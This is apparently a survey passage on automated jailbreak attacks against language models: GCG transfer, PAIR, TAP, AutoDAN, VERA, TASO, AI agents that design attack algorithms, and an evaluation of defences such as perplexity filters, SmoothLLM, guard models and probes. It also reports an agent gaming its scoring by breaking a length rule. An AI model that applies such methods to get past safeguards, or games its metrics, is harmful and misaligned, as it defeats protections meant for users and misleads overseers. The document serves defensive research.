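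Improvements on one test may not carry over to another. When Xiao and colleagues ran I-GCG on Llama 2, it succeeded on 29.8% of requests, a lower rate than plain GCG achieved. They optimised one string on 20 requests and tested it on 200, whereas Jia and colleagues had optimised a separate string for each request.

### Do the strings work on other models?

GCG threatens closed models mainly through transfer, when a string optimised on an open-weight model also works on a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. One string succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the requests alone. When they tried four strings and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9%. Claude 2's rate was only 2.1%.

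Those figures may overstate how well attack strings transfer in general. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that Vicuna, the model they had attacked, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so GPT-3.5 was unusually similar to it. They also found that transfer rose during the first half of a run and then fell while the loss on the source models continued to flatten out, which suggests that the string was becoming too specialised to those models.

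Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 open models and a stricter judge. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer to the open models was inconsistent. Strings from the original combinations of source models did not, on average, increase harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These tests used the same requests that were used to optimise the strings, which should have made success easier.

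The direction of transfer seems to matter. Ball and colleagues found that strings from the better-defended Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. They also found that, on a single model, some strings failed on the request they had been optimised for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in this second kind of transfer. A defender therefore can't assume that a string optimised on a question about detective novels will work mainly on similar questions.

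### Why the usual objective misses strings that transfer

Yang and colleagues argue that the token-forcing objective is partly responsible, because it is stricter than a jailbreak requires. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot complies and starts its reply with "The murderer in *The Blue Teapot* is". The attack has succeeded, but the loss is high because the reply does not begin with "Sure, here is how". Yang and colleagues call this requirement for a set opening the response pattern constraint.

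They also identify a token tail constraint, which arises because the loss covers every token in the target, including punctuation and layout near the end. Models tend to format lists and headings differently, so part of the search goes into overcoming the source model's formatting habits, which does nothing to make other models answer. On this account, strings that would work on many models exist, but the objective favours strings that suit only the source model.

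To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues removed both the response pattern constraint and the token tail constraint, then optimised on Llama 3 8B. Average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Removing only the response pattern constraint gave 44.8%, while removing only the token tail constraint gave 14.1%, so the response pattern constraint accounts for most of the difference. The gains were mainly on weaker models, and success on GPT-4 rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%.

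Yang and colleagues removed the response pattern constraint by stating the desired opening in the prompt, so the model received a plain instruction as well as an optimised string. Such instructions are an old template technique. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a similar instruction with no optimised string raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instruction.

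Xiao and colleagues also state the opening in their test prompt, and their results add to this suspicion. Both teams optimised their strings on Llama 2 7B, used the same judge and tested five of the same target models. GCG's average success rate across those five models, without either team's improvement, is about 27% in Yang and colleagues' results and 49% in Xiao and colleagues'. The strings also differed in length, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap, but published transfer rates for "GCG" clearly do not all measure the same attack.

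### Transfer to recent models

Hofer and colleagues ran the clearest recent test, although it concerns prompt injection. They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B to make an AI agent carry out an unauthorised action, such as sending an email, then tried them on seven other models. Their software checked whether the action had taken place, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of the answer.

| Model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
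|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on much larger models, but lost nearly all of it on other models. Hofer and colleagues included only cases in which a string had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so an attacker starting from scratch would do worse than these figures suggest. Prompt injection also requires the model to perform a specific action correctly, which may be harder to transfer than a willingness to answer.

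Some jailbreak results from 2026 are higher. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised strings on several open models at once, including models that divide text into tokens differently, which is difficult to do with gradients. Their strings succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. But all three models are old, and the method could try up to 20 strings on each request. Xiao and colleagues report 56.7% on a small Gemini 2.5 model, but their prompt stated the desired opening of the reply. They call the model Flash in one place and Flash-Lite in another.

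GCG still works against newer models when the attacker has their weights. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but also finds that larger models are harder to attack and that transfer "remains weak". A string optimised on another model is therefore unlikely to work against the best-defended closed models, and an attacker would do better to search against the target itself, using only its replies.

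## How language models and AI agents search for new attacks

An attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies can still run a search. Nasr and colleagues find the same four-step loop behind most automated attacks:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score each one by how close it came to succeeding.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the search so that the next proposals build on what worked.

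GCG follows this loop. It proposes single-token swaps, scores them by their exact loss, selects the one with the lowest loss and updates the string. Human contestants followed the same loop in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. They wrote a prompt, watched an AI agent respond, picked the attempts that worked and shortened them, because shorter prompts earned more points.

This loop is mainly useful for comparing attacks, which differ in what they propose, how they score it and what they carry over to the next round. It covers both GCG and a person writing prompts by hand, which makes it too general for defenders to use to predict what the next attack will look like.

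### Rewriting a prompt after each reply

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the reply and the score to write a new prompt. For example, the attacker model might send the bookshop's chatbot the librarian's catalogue card, and the chatbot might reply that it can describe the detective but can't name the murderer. The judge model scores this reply 3 out of 10. The reply shows which blank the chatbot left empty, so the attacker model rewrites that part of the card.

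*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that the method often finds a jailbreak in fewer than 20 queries, compared with 256,000 evaluations for a full GCG run. The target model's replies probably help PAIR because they show what went wrong, while the loss GCG uses is only a number. However, the low count describes only the cases in which PAIR succeeds, and these can be rare on well-defended models. In tests on Llama 2 7B reported in *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025), PAIR succeeded on 9.3% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and GCG succeeded on 32.5%.

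*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker model writes several versions of each prompt, so the search branches like a tree. TAP drops versions that seem unlikely to work before sending the rest, which saves queries. Mehrotra and colleagues report success on more than 80% of requests to models including GPT-4o. Lochab and colleagues report only 39.2% for the same method on GPT-3.5, an older model. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is safer.

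### Breeding prompts from older ones

Genetic search is modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, and produces the next generation from the best. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, each round consists of ten prompts designed to make a model leak information. The search keeps the best five, and a language model rewrites them. The search also adds strategies that it has rarely or never tried, so that it doesn't converge too early on one idea.

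AutoDAN starts with a population of hand-written jailbreak templates. It creates new ones by exchanging parts between two templates or by rewording one, and it keeps the highest-scoring ones. The scores depend on the target's token probabilities, so *PAPILLON* (2024) classifies AutoDAN as a grey-box attack.

GPTFuzzer takes its name from fuzzing, a way of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with templates that people wrote. A language model alters them, a classifier checks whether the target's replies are harmful, and successful templates join the pool for further alteration. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and TAP search only among fluent prompts, which leaves out most possible strings.

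### Training the attacker

PAIR's attacker model keeps the same weights throughout a search, so everything it has learned about the target is in the conversation. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker has five tries per session and receives the target's reply and a score after each. The attacker runs 32 sessions for each request, and training adjusts its weights based on the sessions' scores.

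VERA also trains an attacker model, a small one for each forbidden request. Training tries to maximise the average value of

log J(x) + log P(x) − log q(x),

where x is a prompt that the attacker writes, J(x) is the judge's score for the target's reply (between 0 and 1), P(x) is the probability that the attacker model gave to x before training, and q(x) is the probability it gives to x now. The first term rewards success and the second rewards natural text.

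The third term rewards variety, which attackers trained only for success tend to lose. Suppose two prompts work equally well and read equally naturally. If an attacker always writes the same one, q(x) = 1 and the term is 0. If it writes each half the time, q(x) = 0.5, so the term is about 0.69 and the total is higher.

VERA calculates gradients, but only for its own attacker model. It needs nothing from the target except replies, which makes it a black-box attack.

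| Method | What it proposes | How it scores | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single-token swaps | Loss on a chosen opening | The best string in the batch |
| PAIR | A rewritten prompt | A judge model grades the reply | The conversation so far |
| TAP | Several rewrites of each prompt | A check before sending, then a grade for the reply | The most promising branches |
| AutoDAN | Recombined and reworded templates | The target's token probabilities | The best templates |
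| GPTFuzzer | Altered templates | A classifier checks the reply | Templates that succeeded |
| VERA | Prompts from a trained attacker model | Judge's score, naturalness and variety | The attacker model's new weights |

### When the starting templates do the work

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN start with templates that people wrote, some of which already work. Lochab and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking the open model Vicuna 7B with 50 requests. They ran each method once with its usual templates and once with only those that could not jailbreak Vicuna without changes. Both methods did slightly better than VERA with their usual templates when each produced 100 prompts per request, but worse with only the failing templates. Their prompts also shared far more wording with the starting templates than VERA's did with its initial instructions.

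The test is severe because it leaves the two methods with only the weakest templates. It also uses a single, poorly defended model, and Lochab and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But their HarmBench comparison suggests the same dependence on templates. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN raised the success rate from 39.0% with human-written templates to 66.0%. On Llama 2 7B, human-written templates succeeded on 0.8% of requests and AutoDAN on 0.5%. AutoDAN improved on templates that already worked fairly well, but not on ones that rarely worked. Llama 2's stronger defences can't fully explain this, since PAIR reached 9.3% on the same model without a library of templates.

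*PAPILLON* makes the same criticism of attacks that start from earlier successes, and proposes an attack that doesn't. If the dependence is general, defenders have an advantage, because training a model to refuse the public templates may also weaken the attacks that programs generate from them.

### Alternating between a template and a suffix

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, combine a template with an optimised suffix. They reason that an attack has to get past two obstacles. The model must begin its reply in a cooperative way, and it must then go on to give a real answer. Leaving aside the rare replies that start with a refusal and answer anyway,

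P(success) ≈ P(cooperative opening) × P(real answer, given that opening).

A suffix is good at producing the opening but has little control over the rest of the reply, whereas a template can guide the whole reply but often fails to prevent an immediate refusal. Suppose a suffix produces the opening 90% of the time and the model then answers properly in 20% of those cases, for a success rate of 18%. A template produces the opening 10% of the time, but the model then answers properly in 80% of those cases, for a success rate of 8%. If an attack combining the two kept the suffix's 90% and the template's 80%, it would succeed 72% of the time.

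TASO first optimises the suffix with the template fixed. If the attack fails, a language model reads several of the target's replies, summarises how they fell short, and adds instructions to the template to prevent each kind of failure. TASO then optimises the suffix again. On Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 88.0%, compared with 43.9% for GCG and 36.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds up a library of strategies. They took the figures for the older methods from earlier papers and tested TASO on their own random sample of 50 requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

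TASO belongs to several families. Its first template comes from earlier work by people, a language model extends it, and the suffix comes from gradients on open models and random search on closed ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) offers a way to describe such mixtures by separating an attack's search strategy, which generates and selects candidates, from its carrier strategy, which packages the request. AutoDAN introduced a new search strategy but used old carriers. A new method can therefore produce prompts of a kind that defences have already encountered.

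### Agents that write attack algorithms

In all these methods, people wrote the search procedure and a program followed it. *Claudini* instead had AI agents write the procedures. An agent read the code and results of existing attacks, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, studied the result and tried again. This is the same four-step loop, except that the agent proposes a whole algorithm rather than a prompt.

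In the main experiment, the algorithm had a harmless task: find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten tokens chosen at random. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss should indicate a good search method. The agents started with 33 published methods. For comparison, the researchers used a standard program to tune the numerical settings of the best 25, with 100 trials for each method.

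| Algorithm | Loss on the targets used in development | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did far better than tuning the settings of existing attacks. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better on new targets, and GLM-5.1 did worse. Tuning also accounts for a good part of the improvement over the published method, which suggests that many comparisons overstate the advantage of new attacks by leaving older ones at their original settings.

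The agents' results depended on the published methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. The agents had internet access even in the GCG-only runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method.

To build the best algorithm, Claude Opus 4.6 first merged several published methods, then abandoned the result. It kept one of those methods and merged it more successfully with another that it had not yet used. It then added a variant of that second method and tried 46 changes to the numerical settings. *Claudini* finds that most gains came from this kind of recombination and tuning, and that new ideas were rare. Most of the new ideas were ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. In the random-token task, the versions built around them reached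 losses of 0.37 and 0.90, worse than the best recombination.

The agents' algorithms also outperformed existing methods against real safeguards. In these tests, two separate runs by Claude Opus 4.6 targeted the same model and used the same library, but produced very different algorithms. One run merged two published attacks. The other took a third published attack and added iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a solution and improves it again. The technique was new to this use, but a 2003 handbook of optimisation methods had a chapter on it.

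Agents can also converge, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did when they independently arrived at the same central idea in the random-token task. Their agreement is less surprising because both started with the same library and the same strongest method. It's unclear whether agents diverge or converge more often, since only one pair of runs did each.

### Reviving and recombining published jailbreaks

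Most later work with agents has moved from algorithms that need a model's gradients to attacks that use only its replies. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent edit a program that writes jailbreak prompts. They compared three levels of freedom for the agent over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1, starting each time with the same nine techniques.

| What the agent could change | Average success rate in rounds 18–30 | Best round |
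|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

The agent that could only adjust settings soon stopped finding improvements. Each new template gave the second agent one or two rounds of prompts that looked new before they became repetitive again. Letting an agent rewrite the program raised the best result by only two points, which could easily be chance, but later rounds stayed much closer to that level. The third agent invented eight techniques, each of which combined two or more of the original nine and presented the result as an institutional document. Gautam and colleagues used the system to produce two sets of 200 attack prompts for a total of $116 in about 15 hours.

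*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a much larger collection of 47 published jailbreak methods. It turned them into programs with a common format and had an agent revise them, combine them in pairs, or invent new ones. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method, which replaced words with emoji, had almost stopped working, with a success rate of 0.5%. The agent kept the emoji but redesigned the rest of the procedure, which raised the rate to 60.5%. An agent that can redesign the whole procedure can often make old methods work again, whereas AutoDAN could do little with templates that had stopped working. Defences against old templates are therefore less likely to stop new attacks derived from them.

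The agent developed these revisions on the same 50 requests that produced the averages, so some of the gain could be specific to those requests. Ma and colleagues therefore took the attacks that had done best during development and tested them on 50 different requests, both on the four models used in development and on three new ones. Averaging their results by type of attack gives:

| Attacks | Models used in development | New models |
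|---|---|---|
| Five published methods | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Five revised methods | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Three combinations | 95.2% | 71.6% |
| Three newly invented attacks | 85.0% | 55.1% |

The revised and combined attacks kept most of their advantage on new models, while the invented attacks lost the most. One invented attack averaged a 96.5% success rate during development but succeeded on 12% of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best published method reached 80% on that model, and only one of the agent's attacks did better. Each group contains few attacks, so a single attack can shift the average considerably. The attacks labelled "newly invented" may also not be entirely new, because the agent could see all the existing attacks while it worked.

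Two other systems also rely on published ideas. In *AgenticRed* (2026), an agent designed complete attack systems, and the best one used several well-known jailbreak strategies that the agent had learned from its training text. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among existing attack tools, including GCG, and keeps short notes on which choices have worked.

### Known ingredients in unfamiliar combinations

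Experiments consistently find that agents mostly recombine known attacks, but their design encourages that result. Nearly all of them give the agent a library of attacks and reward it for beating them, which it can do quickly by borrowing from them. *Claudini* also had agents run a full attack before they could learn anything from it, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas along the way. For this reason, it treats the originality its agents showed as a lower bound on what they could do.

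Even if new attacks use the same mechanisms as old ones, a defender may not be able to tell which combinations will work. Ma and colleagues broke their 65 successful attacks into 364 distinct mechanisms. The most common mechanisms did not consistently belong to the strongest attacks, so a defender couldn't simply concentrate on those.

That seems to conflict with the results of Timm and colleagues, whose expert did far better than random assembly by relying on a small set of effective techniques. The difference may partly reflect how the studies selected their attacks. The agent had already refined all 65 attacks over several rounds and discarded changes that didn't help. This would have removed most useless mechanisms, making the rest look more equal than they would in a random collection. The 364 mechanisms are also much narrower than the 67 primitives on the leaderboard. A defender might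 be able to predict which broad techniques an attacker will choose, but not how the attacker will combine them.

Agents also reduce the time and skill needed to create a new combination. Ma and colleagues had two coding agents try to get Gemini 3.8 Flash to comply with 20 requests, with ten queries allowed for each. Kimi-Code succeeded on 25% of the requests without a library of attacks, 50% with the 47 published methods, and 75% when the library also included the improved versions. Grok-Build improved less, from 30% without the library to 50% with all of it. Someone who obtains such a library therefore needs an agent capable of using it, but doesn't need to know how the attacks work.

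Experts still have to build the library and supervise the agents. In one *Claudini* run, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed and by trying many random seeds. The loss during development fell sharply, but the algorithm did no better on new targets. An attacker who didn't notice would have wasted the rest of the run.

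Defenders can run the same search before they release a model. *Claudini* argues that a claim of robustness is credible only if the defence has survived attacks by such agents. But a single search finds only a sample of the possible attacks, since a second run may produce a quite different algorithm.

*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a team that took this advice. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol design attacks on their own defence using six requests, and kept 100 others for a single final test. They asked it to keep proposing different kinds of algorithm instead of refining one. The successful attack descended from the algorithm that Kimi K2.6 had written in the random-token task. Within about seven months, one agent's attack had become a starting point for another's, so defenders now have to count attacks designed by agents among the known ingredients.

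## What each type of defence detects, and what combining defences adds

Most defences against jailbreaks, other than training the model on attacks, rely on one of five signals: how probable the prompt's text is, whether small edits break the attack, what the prompt means, what activations it produces in the model, or how the model's reply begins. An attack that doesn't affect the signal a defence relies on will get past that defence, even if the attack is old or crude. Developers therefore often combine several defences, hoping that each will detect attacks the others miss.

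### Unlikely text

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model gives a low probability. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), summed from t = 1 to n,

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. This equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

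With invented probabilities, and one token per word, a fluent sentence and a scrambled version of it compare like this:

| Text | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens early | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| early The opens shop | 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005, 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |

Both texts are harmless, so perplexity does not measure harm. It works against GCG because GCG's strings usually resemble the scrambled sentence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

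The filter can miss a short string in a long prompt, because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 follow 180 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 16. Some filters therefore measure short stretches of the prompt separately.

Fluent attacks lack the high perplexity that perplexity filters look for. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open-weight models. Their perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. This is partly true by definition, because they define the "semantic" jailbreaks they study as fluent prompts with ordinary perplexity, but it does confirm that such prompts are publicly available.

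The filter also doesn't separate optimised attacks from hand-written ones. It will probably miss AutoDAN's optimised prompts because they are fluent, and it may well block a hand-written cipher template.

### Fragility under small edits

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. If most replies are refusals, it returns a refusal, and if most are answers, it returns an answer. It detects attacks that stop working when their text changes slightly.

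GCG strings are fragile in this way because they depend on exact tokens, and changing one character can replace a token with several others. Pratap and colleagues summarise published results in which changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. Hand-written templates, such as the librarian's catalogue card, are much less fragile because they still make sense with a few spelling mistakes.

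The vote magnifies whatever usually happens to a single copy. If the edits break the attack in each copy with probability α, independently of the other copies, the chance that they break it in most of N copies, where N is odd, is

Σ C(N,t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = (N + 1)/2 to N.

If each edited copy of a prompt has an 80% chance of stopping the attack (α = 0.8), a majority vote over five copies has a 94% chance. If α is 0.3, the vote has only a 16% chance, which is worse than the 30% chance with a single edited copy. Pratap and colleagues found that character edits could raise the success rate of fluent jailbreaks.

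Erase-and-Check relies on a related property, that the attack sits in a removable piece of text. It deletes more and more tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If a forbidden request is followed by an attack string of at most d tokens, and the defence tries every deletion up to d tokens, one deletion leaves exactly the original request. The defence is then, on average, at least as accurate as its filter is on plain requests. This guarantee does not cover a request rewritten as a story, because no deletion recovers the original. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, the number of tokens erased made no difference to the success rate.

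### Meaning

A guard model reads the prompt, the answer or both, and classifies them as allowed or forbidden. It can recognise a forbidden question inside a catalogue card or in front of a nonsense string, as long as the question is still legible. Detection is harder when the attack changes the question itself. For example, instead of asking who the murderer is in *The Blue Teapot*, a customer might ask which characters would be free to appear in a sequel. A guard model that also reads answers may still catch the attack, because a useful reply has to reveal the secret in some form.

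*SoK*, the survey that sorts attacks into seven types, also tested defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It measures each defence by the share of an attack's successes that the defence prevents:

defence success rate = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) / ASR without it.

Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, prevented 98% of GPTFuzzer's successes on Mistral and 96% on Llama. For PAIR, the figures were 25% and 0%. A likely explanation is that GPTFuzzer alters the template and inserts the request unchanged, while PAIR can rewrite the request along with everything around it. The attacks' family doesn't explain the difference, since both are search-based and use a language model to write candidates.

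### Internal activations

A probe reads the activations that the model computes while it processes a prompt. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers learned from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The defence blocks a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold. This costs very little, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

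In principle, a probe could recognise a forbidden request in any form that the model understands. *SoK* tested Hidden State Guard, a classifier based on activations, against 13 attacks on Mistral and Llama. It prevented at least 96% of successes on both models for 11 of the attacks. The exceptions were an attack that spreads the request over several turns and one that translates it into other languages. Hidden State Guard prevented 20% of the translation attack's successes on Mistral and 49% on Llama, while Llama Guard prevented 87% and 72%. The models presumably understood the translated requests well enough to answer them, but their activations did not resemble those the classifier had learned to block.

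Some defences change the activations instead of classifying them. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences that intervene while the model writes its reply. One, CAST, shifts the activations in a direction computed beforehand. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of AutoDAN prompts that failed from 30% to 100%, but every cipher prompt still succeeded. On Gemma 2 9B, it made little difference to either attack. The effectiveness of a single direction can therefore vary greatly with the attack and the model. This may depend on whether different attacks work the same way inside the model.

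Dang and colleagues propose a defence that uses no fixed direction. It stopped 99% of both the AutoDAN and the cipher prompts on Llama 3.1, but they did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

### The first words of the reply

A safety prompt is an instruction that the operator adds to every conversation, reminding the model to refuse forbidden requests. It makes refusal more likely by changing the probabilities of the reply's first tokens, but it doesn't classify anything. Many jailbreaks, including GCG, change the same probabilities to make refusal less likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

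A defence's effect also depends on the model's own training, because a reminder to refuse can do little for a model that has learned to refuse only weakly. In *SoK*'s tests, a safety prompt called SelfReminder prevented 78% of PAIR's successes on Llama 3 8B but only 15% on Mistral 7B. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, report similar falls in attack success, from 50% to 10% on a Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on a Llama model, but they used only 20 prompts per model and a judge with known faults.

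### Several defences against the same attacks

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested many defences on the same sets of ready-made attack prompts, with Qwen2.5-72B as the target. It also measured how often each defence made the model refuse harmless requests, both ordinary and suspicious-looking.

| Defence | DAN templates | GCG | Random search | PAIR | Ordinary requests refused | Suspicious-looking requests refused |
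|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 7.0% | 83.0% | 45.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Safety prompt | 38.2% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 6.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 10.3% | 0.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% |

The safety prompt reduced the success rate of random search from 83% to 12% but hardly affected the "Do Anything Now" templates. This difference fits the signal the prompt acts on, if the random search, like the one described earlier, looks for text that forces a particular opening. Templates that change how the model interprets the whole conversation depend less on forcing an opening. The GCG column is uninformative because the ready-made strings succeeded little more often than plain requests, which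 worked 5% of the time.

SmoothLLM refused nearly all harmless requests, so its apparent success at stopping every attack is weak evidence that it can detect them. A program that refused every request would stop the attacks just as well. SmoothLLM also made each reply take about 14 times as long. Llama Guard 2 and 3 have such high refusal rates that their low attack success rates are also weak evidence of detection.

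These drawbacks may be due to how Yin and colleagues set up the defences. In another experiment, a smoothing defence raised a model's refusal rate on suspicious-looking harmless requests from 16% to 31%. That increase is substantial, but 31% is still far below 98%.

### Seven defences and an attacker who knows them

The other experiment, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), tested seven defences separately and together. Two are probes, one at an early layer of the model and one at a middle layer. The others are a perplexity-type filter that examines 16 tokens at a time, a smoothing defence with four copies, a guard model, a safety prompt, and a simple statistic that looks for unusual tokens without using a model. The researchers set the thresholds of the filter, the statistic and the probes to block 1% of a separate collection of general instructions.

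The main target was Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly defended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could not study how defences fail together if the defences rarely failed. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B with the same 100 forbidden requests.

Two attacks adapted to each defence. A genetic search recombined fluent sentences placed before the request, and typically tried 720 candidates per request. An attacker model rewrote its prompts after reading the target's replies, and tried only 24. The researchers also sent the plain requests and added one fixed, previously optimised suffix to each of them. The success rates on Vicuna were:

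| Defence | Plain request | Fixed suffix | Genetic search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity-type filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Smoothing | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Safety prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |

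With the same threshold, the perplexity-type filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the 100 fluent prompts that the researchers checked from the genetic search.

The guard model looks by far the best defence when tested only against genetic search, whose success rate it cut from 74% to 3%. But the attacker model succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many candidates, so a bigger search can't explain its higher success rate. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model flagged the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the attacker model reworded the request itself until it appeared harmless. This agrees with Llama Guard's poor results against PAIR.

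Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against the guard model. But about 78% failed with no defence, so the guard model added very little. The safety prompt worked best against this attacker, reducing its success rate to 7%, but had no effect on the genetic search. The genetic search was longer and may have had enough attempts to overcome the safety prompt's influence on the opening of the reply. An operator who tested only one of these attacks would probably choose the wrong defence for the other.

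The comparison is biased slightly against the defences, because each search against a defence continued from prompts already found for the undefended model. On a sample weighted towards difficult cases, the automated judge also missed 31% of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful. Using the human labels where available raised the success rates by at most six percentage points, far too little to change the guard model's result under genetic search.

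### A good score and no protection

A standard measure of accuracy can be very misleading. The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning it would score a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts that the genetic search produced in three runs.

The probe blocked prompts that scored above −5.2, but the search had moved the attack prompts well into the harmless range, with a highest score of −10.5. The AUROC describes how well the probe separated the prompts in its test set, which contained no prompts designed to lower the score.

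The threshold was also unreliable on harmless prompts. It was set to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble the forbidden requests. The early-layer probe was worse. It separated two collections of harmless text more accurately than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the same attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when there was no defence. The probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway, so a defence's block rate can greatly overstate how much it helps.

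Smoothing also behaved differently on Llama 2, where the search succeeded on 50% of requests with smoothing and a separate search succeeded on 15% without it. Most of this gap arose because the search against smoothing found stronger prompts. On identical prompts, the success rate was 53% with smoothing and 42% without, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, the vote would explain it, because smoothing returns an answer when most of the edited copies get one, even if the model would have refused the original prompt.

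### When two defences fail together

Combining defences helps most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose that one defence fails on a share p₁ of attack prompts and another on a share p₂. If an attack succeeds only when both fail, its success rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

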